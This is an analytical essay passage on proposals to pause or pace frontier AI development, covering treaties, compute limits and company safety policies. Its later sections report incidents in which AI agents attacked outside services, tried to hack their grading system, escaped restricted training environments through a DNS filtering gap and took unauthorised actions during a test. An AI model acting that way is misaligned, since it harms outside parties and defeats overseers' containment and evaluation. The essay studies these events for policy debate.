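A more serious problem is that no outside body could enforce the treaty against the United States or China. A surprise inspection of a suspected site requires the council's unanimous consent, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft lets each country gather its own intelligence on the other and forbids both to interfere with methods such as satellite monitoring. But the commentary's examples of force are the cyberattack and air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and neither Iran nor Iraq could have hit back at the United States on anything like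 equal terms. The draft would therefore put companies and smaller states under outside enforcement, while the two largest powers would have to rely on each other's interest in keeping the agreement.

The policy writer Dean Ball has raised a more basic objection, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes seriously in *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*. Ball argues that the American government is racing to put AI into its military and would rather control the technology than stop it. A pause would give that government more leverage over AI companies. Mowshowitz accepts the risk and thinks a government takeover could be worse than the present course. But he also thinks the present course will probably end badly, and that a bad enough position justifies a gamble. He would change his mind if the government behaved unreasonably enough.

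### The limit would fall on chips

Isolation would have been a rule about how people use software. Once a model is available, anyone with a little programming skill can connect it to a browser or an email account, and Yudkowsky and Soares observe that small developers do so as soon as they can. But frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of their main processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Scher guesses that about three factories make all of the processors. Large data centres are also hard to hide, since each H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home.

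For the largest training runs, at least, this answers Amir's complaint that AI is spread too widely to inspect.

This reply doesn't address the problem that led Scher and colleagues to propose restricting research. A commenter on *Is Pausing AI Possible*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that even a strictly enforced compute cap would only slow AI down by a factor of two to four, because developers would find more efficient methods and spread training across many sites. On that view, calling the policy a pause is misleading. MIRI's draft would restrict that work too, but this requires controlling what people think about and tell each other, which is hard because ideas are neither scarce nor visible.

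Scher admits that checking a research ban is one of the plan's weak points, though he is somewhat reassured by how few people do the research. He and his colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. He warns that the small number only helps while people do most of the research. If AI systems did it, inspectors would have to work out what existing models were being asked to do, which he expects to be much harder.

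The ban might also fail in American courts. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, comes up with it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that law is compatible with free speech.

So the advantage of acting on chips is real, but it belongs to the cap. The research restrictions, which the cap needs if it is to last, are much more like isolation: somebody would have to stop a large number of people from doing something cheap and useful in private. (How to measure and check the cap is a large subject of its own.)

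### Nobody made isolation a rule

No government ever required isolation, so advocates can fairly say that its history includes no example of a binding limit eroding. At most, that history shows that companies won't voluntarily adopt an expensive precaution, which advocates of a treaty already believe.

Critics could answer that the pressure kept anyone from making the rule in the first place, and that an unsigned treaty fails as completely as a broken one. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, a contribution to the 2023 debate, argues that this is a bad reason to withhold support, because good ideas never get started if people back only the policies that others already back. That is sensible advice for a campaigner, but it doesn't make a treaty more likely to pass.

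In the comments on that essay, a sceptic posed much the same challenge that Belrose's readers had faced, to name a comparably powerful technology that the world had given up. Another commenter linked to a list of technologies that people had held back, including vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to get results sooner. The list valued these trials at $1 trillion to $10 trillion, more than the three big AI labs were worth at the time. The sceptic replied that a vaccine company can't charge anywhere near what its vaccine is worth to the public, and that a country with better vaccines can't depose its neighbour's government. This seems right, and it suggests that critics should look at who would get the benefit. Societies often give up large benefits that are spread thinly over everyone, but are far less ready to give up a benefit that one company or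 army could keep for itself.

Advocates point to arms control treaties that restrained powerful armies. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for nearly every article of their draft. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships, and under the START treaty of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. Both treaties set limits below what the parties already had, as MIRI's cap would. But the team says these cases show only that governments can agree to such measures, not that the measures would work for AI. Scher also lists ways AI is different. Private companies develop it, the same capabilities make it both useful and dangerous, and much less of the world agrees that it is dangerous. He compared the CFC market, worth about $10 billion when governments banned the chemicals, with Nvidia's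 shares, worth $4 trillion by the time of his talk. Comparing sales with a stock-market value exaggerates the gap, but it is still very large. A single failure would also matter more. The draft's commentary argues that one superintelligence built outside an agreement would be as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war.

### A button for later

A related proposal separates the ability to pause from the decision to do so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system that could prevent the training of dangerously powerful AI by restricting access to computing power. Most of the team are independent researchers, and one, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to PauseAI, the largest activist group campaigning for a pause. PauseAI would use the button today, but its *Building the Pause Button* says that most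 experts seem to agree a pause might be wise if AI developed too fast, and that no such button exists yet. People who disagree about when to pause could therefore still agree to build the button.

Mowshowitz is one of them. He doesn't think the United States and China should pause yet, but he wants them to prepare the technology and the diplomacy so that they could.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to wait too long. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be far more intrusive. Chips would also spread while governments waited. Scher adds that a government expecting inspectors in a year's time might use the year to build a secret data centre.

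The two plans are more similar than they look, since the first three stages of MIRI's gradual start amount to building a button, but they differ in when the hardest political decision comes. A government could support the button and take credit for it without ever pressing it, and companies could keep training unless it did. A government that signed MIRI's treaty would be accepting the cap itself, and would then need China's consent to remove the cap or twelve months to leave the treaty.

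### Would advocates pause alone?

Leicht expects a campaign for a mutual pause to end in a one-sided pause. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, complains about opponents who argue as if advocates had asked for a one-sided pause from the start. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes PauseAI's statement that a treaty "also needs to be signed by China". It also quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

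Many readers thought Alexander had invented a foolish opponent. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* he replied that good objections to a pause exist, as his dialogue had said, but that the public debate rarely reaches them. He guessed that about 80% of the articles he had read against a pause followed the pattern. Mowshowitz agrees that most such debates go this way. Neither made a proper count. One reader who looked for prominent opponents named three: Reid Hoffman, who makes the argument about China; James Pethokoukis, who makes it along with two others; and Dean Ball, who doesn't make it.

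The same reader noticed that neither the 2023 open letter nor the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* explicitly asks for an international agreement. Someone who had read only those two could reasonably wonder what the signatories wanted America to do if China refused.

That is the better version of the opponents' complaint. Another commenter suggested asking what advocates would do if China rejected a mutual pause, and thought their rhetoric strongly implied they would pause anyway. People who believe everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence don't sound as if they would go back to building it.

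Some advocates would support a pause even without a treaty. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* calls even a voluntary, temporary halt "obviously a good idea", though not enough by itself. If the leading companies stopped, the essay argues, the world might gain years to set up a global pause. Its author isn't worried that less responsible developers would then get ahead, because he expects the same catastrophe whoever builds superintelligence first. As Mowshowitz understands it, PauseAI would welcome almost anything that stopped a leading lab, including the US government's recent attempt to punish Anthropic for refusing to give the government unrestricted use of its models.

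Manheim objected in the comments that progress would jump when a short pause ended, as Belrose also fears. He would rather have three years to prepare and a 50% chance of controlling AI than a two-year pause, a rushed eighteen months and a 10% chance. The essay's author answered that nobody could solve the problem in three years either way, so even six extra months for governments to act would be worth having. They disagree mostly about how likely disaster is without a pause. Someone who thinks it nearly certain would see almost no downside to a one-sided pause.

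For everyone else, a unilateral American pause has drawbacks. Chinese developers might slow down too if they had fewer American models to copy, but the American lead would probably still shrink, leaving American labs less time to spend on safety later. An American government known to favour stopping regardless would also have less to bargain with, since China could get the pause without signing anything. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem because the United States couldn't carry it out alone. Every decision of the treaty's council requires China's consent, and no training run above 10²² FLOP can start until a Chinese inspector has approved it.

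## The position between: slowing without halting

Some people who fear advanced AI as much as pause advocates do have not campaigned for a pause, because they doubt they would get the one they want. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, explained this view in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built transformative AI soon and without changing their approach much. If everyone agreed with him, he wrote, governments would stop all general improvement of AI, along with the chipmaking and algorithm research that contribute to it. They would let developers go a little further whenever the risk was negligible, then stop them again, possibly for decades.

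Karnofsky feared a "partial pause", partly because, as Belrose argued, researchers might move abroad and progress might leap ahead when the ban ended. He also feared that rules relying on honesty would drive out the most cautious developers.

Karnofsky compared two imaginary American pauses. In one, Congress caps training runs at the current level, with broad public support. He thought this would probably be good, even if enforcement were weak at first and no other country had joined. In the other, a president imposes a pause by executive order, which the next president will probably cancel. He thought this would be bad, though he had little confidence in either judgement. Enforcement is patchy in both cases and neither pause restrains chips or algorithms, so they differ mainly in how long they would last and how seriously other countries would take them. His reasoning suggests that a pause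 likely to erode may be worse than none.

Karnofsky put his effort into responsible scaling policies instead. A company with such a policy commits in advance to stop if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. He hoped that even people who thought the danger remote would accept a conditional pause, and that governments would later impose stricter rules than the companies had. One commenter noticed that the passages of Anthropic's policy under discussion gave no length for a pause or conditions for restarting. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her, and another commenter wondered how much that had influenced him.

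### A request for brakes

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

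They agree with the critics of a pause that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. But they conclude that the world needs a way to slow everyone down together, and that it doesn't yet have one.

The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so their request is closer to the Compute Pause Button than to the open letter of 2023. An executive could sign it without immediately changing anything at work. That probably helped it attract so many senior people, but their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they would accept a burdensome limit.

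"Pacing" is a vague word, and some of the letter's readers tried to define it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to holding off on attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can switch the engine off. On that reading, AI could keep improving as fast as it does today.

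Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, had already argued for "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He argues that safety research takes time even if AI systems do most of it. Some people oppose any slowdown even though they admit that there are realistic cases in which humanity would survive only by slowing down. Carlsmith writes that their plan for those cases amounts to dying.

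This is a strong argument for having brakes, but Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about whether they would work, more so for international agreements than for domestic law. Like MIRI's researchers, he thinks better algorithms could shorten the time that any limit on compute stays effective. He also worries that restraint could concentrate power, give authoritarian governments an advantage, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

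Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops further progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving further steps once they are safe enough. A pause needs only red-lighting, at least at first, but a managed slowdown needs both, because somebody has to examine each new step and decide whether it can go ahead. Carlsmith thinks an international body would find this hard unless the participating countries shared algorithms and other secrets. A slowdown may therefore require rival governments to trust each other more than a pause would, even though it demands a smaller sacrifice from them.

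### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September 2026. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers much more about what goes wrong. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment research.

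Karnofsky disagreed in 2023, writing that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the best models. The signatories of that year's open letter also wanted time for more than research, including new regulators and liability rules. Amodei now lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, but the public could have used that time in 2023 too. His argument is a stronger case for slowing down now than against having slowed down in 2023.

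Two developments changed his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He writes that it has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 and, if unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that other companies, including his own, have had less serious incidents.

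His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, roughly the access an employee has. They check that it follows its own safety practices, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
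3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He says that none of this means halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

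Advocates of a mutual pause can answer the point about authoritarian states, because a mutual pause would stop them too. Amodei's third step relies on some of the same cooperation. If American inspectors could confirm that China was keeping to a speed limit, they could probably confirm a halt, which is simpler to check. China might still agree to a speed limit and refuse a halt. But Amodei's main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether developers can learn to build AI safely in the time that pacing would give them. If they can, a halt would delay large benefits for little gain, but if they can't, pacing would only postpone the disaster.

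### Three kinds of limit

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. He still calls a pause a blunder, because AI development would resume later in a worse position, but he wants governments to be able to choose the speed of development. He expects politicians to be alarmed soon by how fast AI is progressing. If nobody has prepared a careful method by then, he thinks they will use a crude one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two or telling chief executives that AI self-improvement is banned.

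In March Leicht argued that one country refusing to join could ruin a pause. He now thinks American politicians might slow AI down whether or not China agrees, partly because the American lead is large enough. He also tells people who dislike regulation that a moderate slowdown might spare the industry a much harsher crackdown later.

Leicht describes three types of pacing, which he would combine in sequence. Input limits reduce the resources that go into improving AI, usually compute. They are easy to measure and to agree on, but he thinks companies could game them fairly easily. Safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before going further. Speed limits cap the amount of progress allowed at a time.

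Amodei's November essay includes proposals of the last two types. He wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Lifland (2026) quotes many of the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

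The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

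Some researchers treat a pause as one form of pacing. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear, in one country or worldwide. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues therefore include a temporary pause as their first and simplest option. They would then move to limits that allow some training, such as letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Their ideal is a legal ceiling on risk, perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors judging whether each company stays below it. But they admit that these judgements are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse them.

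### Cheaper to keep, easier to stretch

The critics' argument about erosion depends on how heavily a restriction burdens the people under it, and pacing burdens them less than a pause does. Companies keep training models and still release better products, only later. Fewer chips pile up unused, so there is less of a jump to fear when the limit ends. Secret cheating also brings a smaller advantage, because the cheater's rivals are still advancing.

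One commenter on *We're Not Ready* thought that a pause of more than ten years that included hardware would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia, and that the public would never support the loss of jobs and share value. A 90-day wait before a company uses its newest model for research would not threaten losses on that scale.

On the other hand, pacing makes violations harder to define. A halt bans every frontier training run, but pacing allows some, and somebody has to decide which.

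Safety gates are the most exposed to this problem. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, discusses requiring companies to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under great pressure to let progress continue. He expects companies to go on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". The rule would stay in force but no longer restrain anyone, and voters and foreign governments would find this erosion hard to see.

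A waiting period leaves less room for judgement, because anyone can count the days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a "hash" of each saved version of a model, a short fingerprint that identifies its exact contents. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at perhaps 10 and rising to 90. The rule is vague about which models it covers, because it applies only to those "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. The developer would make that judgement first and face a penalty if it was wrong. An auditor could also allow early use in an emergency, which would give companies a reason to claim one.

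The erosion argument therefore applies only partly to pacing. Companies and governments have less reason to repeal or openly break a limit on pace than a full pause, but they have more ways to weaken it indirectly. A fixed waiting period seems likely to hold up better than a limit that depends on a judgement about safety.

### How much time pacing would gain

The least demanding limits may also gain too little time. The AI Futures Project modelled Amodei's waiting period, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Lifland writes that, in the median case, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both estimates are very uncertain. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean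 (2026) write that a cap on the share of compute that companies spend on improving AI might gain about a year, which they still consider most likely insufficient.

Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

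In the model, the waiting period at its initial length adds less than half a year, short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. A longer wait and his other measures might make up the difference, but the slowdown would then have greater downsides. MIRI's researchers estimated that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That lead is long enough for a delay of a few months, but not for one of two years unless export controls widen it or China slows down too. A two-year slowdown would also give companies and governments many of the same reasons to defect as a pause would.

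This is a serious problem for the middle position, though how serious depends on how much time safety requires. A limit could be useful without much sacrifice if a few extra months of testing would prevent most accidents, but it would take a treaty if Lifland is right that safety requires much more time.

Lifland and colleagues point out that a slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal, so the American lead would shrink more slowly than one would expect from a simple count of months.

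### Who would set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects from the opposite direction. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom, and believes Amodei is sincere. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. He describes Amodei's plan as a set of proposals that all benefit Anthropic and can be revised whenever they get in its way.

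Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's funders paid them as well as Anthropic pays its own staff, they would hardly be independent, but if they earned a fifth as much for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He thinks the arrangement would be more like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, than like modern bank supervision.

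In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) are similarly suspicious of Amodei's second step. Competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and Hanley and Rao call AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

Amodei's November proposals answer part of Karpf's objection to the September essay. Government agencies would run mandatory tests and the government could block models, which would give outsiders the authority that Karpf says they lack. Lifland's group expects disputes over which models to block, but still considers this system better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

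Karpf argues more broadly that an industry should not design its own regulation, and a law based on Amodei's outline would not fully answer that objection. Lifland writes that his group considers capping the compute used for AI research more promising than blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and that Amodei disagrees. Amodei may have good technical reasons for preferring thresholds, but thresholds depend on the kind of safety judgement that Westover expects to bend under commercial pressure. A legislature that wanted its limits to last would have reason to get a second opinion on that choice from someone who does not sell AI models.

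## Whether companies have held back on their own

The critics' first premise is that no firm could realistically hold back alone. OpenAI's early history can't show whether this is true, but later cases are better tests. Since 2023, several companies have promised to stop training under certain conditions, and in 2026 two of them stopped some training.

The closest thing to a direct test came slightly earlier, in the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, and decided not to release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known name in AI. By waiting, Anthropic lost its chance to be first and did not prevent the race, but the delay didn't ruin the company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic's leaked share prospectus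 described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. A firm could evidently survive a wait of a few months in 2022, when it had few serious rivals.

### The six months after the open letter

No major lab agreed to the pause that the open letter of March 2023 requested. In April, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. Although this resembled compliance, Altman also criticised the letter, and OpenAI continued to extend GPT-4.

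Other companies were openly building new models. In April, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors that it planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch them. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next flagship model. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July.

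Most of the letter's signatories were not training a frontier model and so had nothing to pause. Elon Musk, who signed it, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July, and the company released its first model, Grok, in November.

These six months provide little evidence about whether a pause would erode, because no lab had promised to pause. But a public request with tens of thousands of signatures did not get even one leading lab to begin one.

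### Promises to stop, and how companies rewrote them

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the letter's six months would have run out. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Karnofsky hoped governments would later turn this kind of conditional pause into law.

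Anthropic broadened the exception in the October 2024 edition, saying it might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for a stricter tier of protection so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that tier.

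In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise itself. Version 3 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and several of the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations. In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. According to TIME, it would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors continued. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change.

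The original promise lasted 29 months, and Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for withdrawing it. This is the best evidence for the critics' first premise, better than anything in the history of isolation, because a company made an explicit commitment and then explained why it could not keep it alone. It also fits Belrose's prediction that a pause would weaken through its definitions and exceptions. The promise's exception covered a rogue state in 2023 and any careless competitor by 2024, and by 2026 it had more or less become the general policy.

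OpenAI made a similar change earlier. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards each level of capability requires. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

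Those conditions are stricter than critics of the clause sometimes acknowledge, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them. If several companies adopted the same clause, the least careful developer could gradually lower everyone's standards, while each company could still claim to be more careful than the one with the next-lower standards.

Between these two revisions, in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, made a joint promise at a summit in Seoul. They would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. Anthropic's 2026 revision is hard to reconcile with that promise, unless a threshold can depend on what other companies are doing.

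### The pauses of summer 2026

Five months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic and OpenAI both began pausing. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They also attacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

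On 18 August OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the attack, it stopped all frontier model jobs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining on a huge body of text, and trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

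This was a real but partial sacrifice. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

The episode also tested OpenAI's framework, whose April 2025 edition required the company to halt further development of any model with a "Critical" level of capability until it had specified safeguards strong enough for that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused many of the jobs on Astra but let others continue under its strictest controls, and it moved safety work into the new environments first. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and the model was so heavily used that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui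 (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

OpenAI could answer that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then, and the changes it announced in August did make its requirements stricter. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework just as the framework's toughest rule began to apply. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had kept the old rule or replaced it.

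Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own about two weeks later. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The company built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

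Both companies announced these pauses only after they had begun. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

OpenAI soon had to pause training again. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its DNS filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). DNS translates website names into numerical addresses, and filtering it is one way to keep a computer off the internet. A Reuters story carried by KSL dates the incident to 2 September, but the September reports support the later date. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made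 after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

This time OpenAI halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, until 1 October. Eight days into the halt, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called that standard aspirational.

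OpenAI continued its commercial work while training was halted. On 29 September, with its strongest models still idle in the research clusters, it held its annual developer conference and announced a long list of products, including a new personal assistant. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the company's restraint in August and September came after it had passed up easier chances to act.

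### Isolation comes back for training

OpenAI restarted frontier training without live internet access. It also launched a campaign to look for weaknesses that could let models out of isolated environments, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, describes the ban as a response to a series of incidents. Anthropic had already cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

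OpenAI's WebGPT had live web access while it trained in 2021, and its team wrote that the burden of proof for such access should grow as models became more capable. Almost five years later OpenAI reversed course, deciding that it could not meet that burden for its frontier models. The decision also went against the security specialists who had argued that summer for giving test environments controlled internet access. Isolation can therefore return after an incident, even at a company under intense competitive pressure, so the critics' account, in which commerce steadily erodes isolation, is too simple.

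But OpenAI restored isolation only where customers would hardly notice it. A model trained offline can still browse the web for subscribers after release. Yudkowsky and Soares based their argument on the value of products that can read a customer's email, and nobody has taken that ability away. Commercial pressure can explain why OpenAI isolated training but left its products connected, because cutting off a training cluster slows researchers down and makes some kinds of practice harder, while cutting off ChatGPT would remove much of what people pay for.

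The restored isolation is also imperfect. The day before OpenAI announced it, the testing groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. The September escape had also begun in an environment that was supposed to be restricted. A company can therefore lose isolation without deciding to relax it. This is closer to what worried Yudkowsky in 2002 than to the commercial erosion that came later. By early December the ban had lasted about two months. OpenAI's earlier restrictions lasted between 9 and 26 months, so it's much too soon to say whether this one will last longer.

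### How much Anthropic's six weeks buy

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage in full. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief could use to copy the model. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he would extend it if necessary.

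Anthropic appears to have delayed before losing control of anything, which is a significant change after the September halt. In August, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher had welcomed the first pauses and asked the companies to act before losing control next time.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay could use up half of that lead.

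The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay has a far smaller effect. The group runs its model of AI progress with and without a given policy, under a wide range of assumptions, to estimate how much the policy changes when particular capabilities arrive. Lifland writes that in the median case, Anthropic's delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

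The estimate is low because Anthropic is delaying one pretraining run while its research continues. Its staff can presumably keep improving their methods, running smaller experiments and training existing models further. They can apply what they learn to the big run when it starts in January, and so recover much of the lost time.

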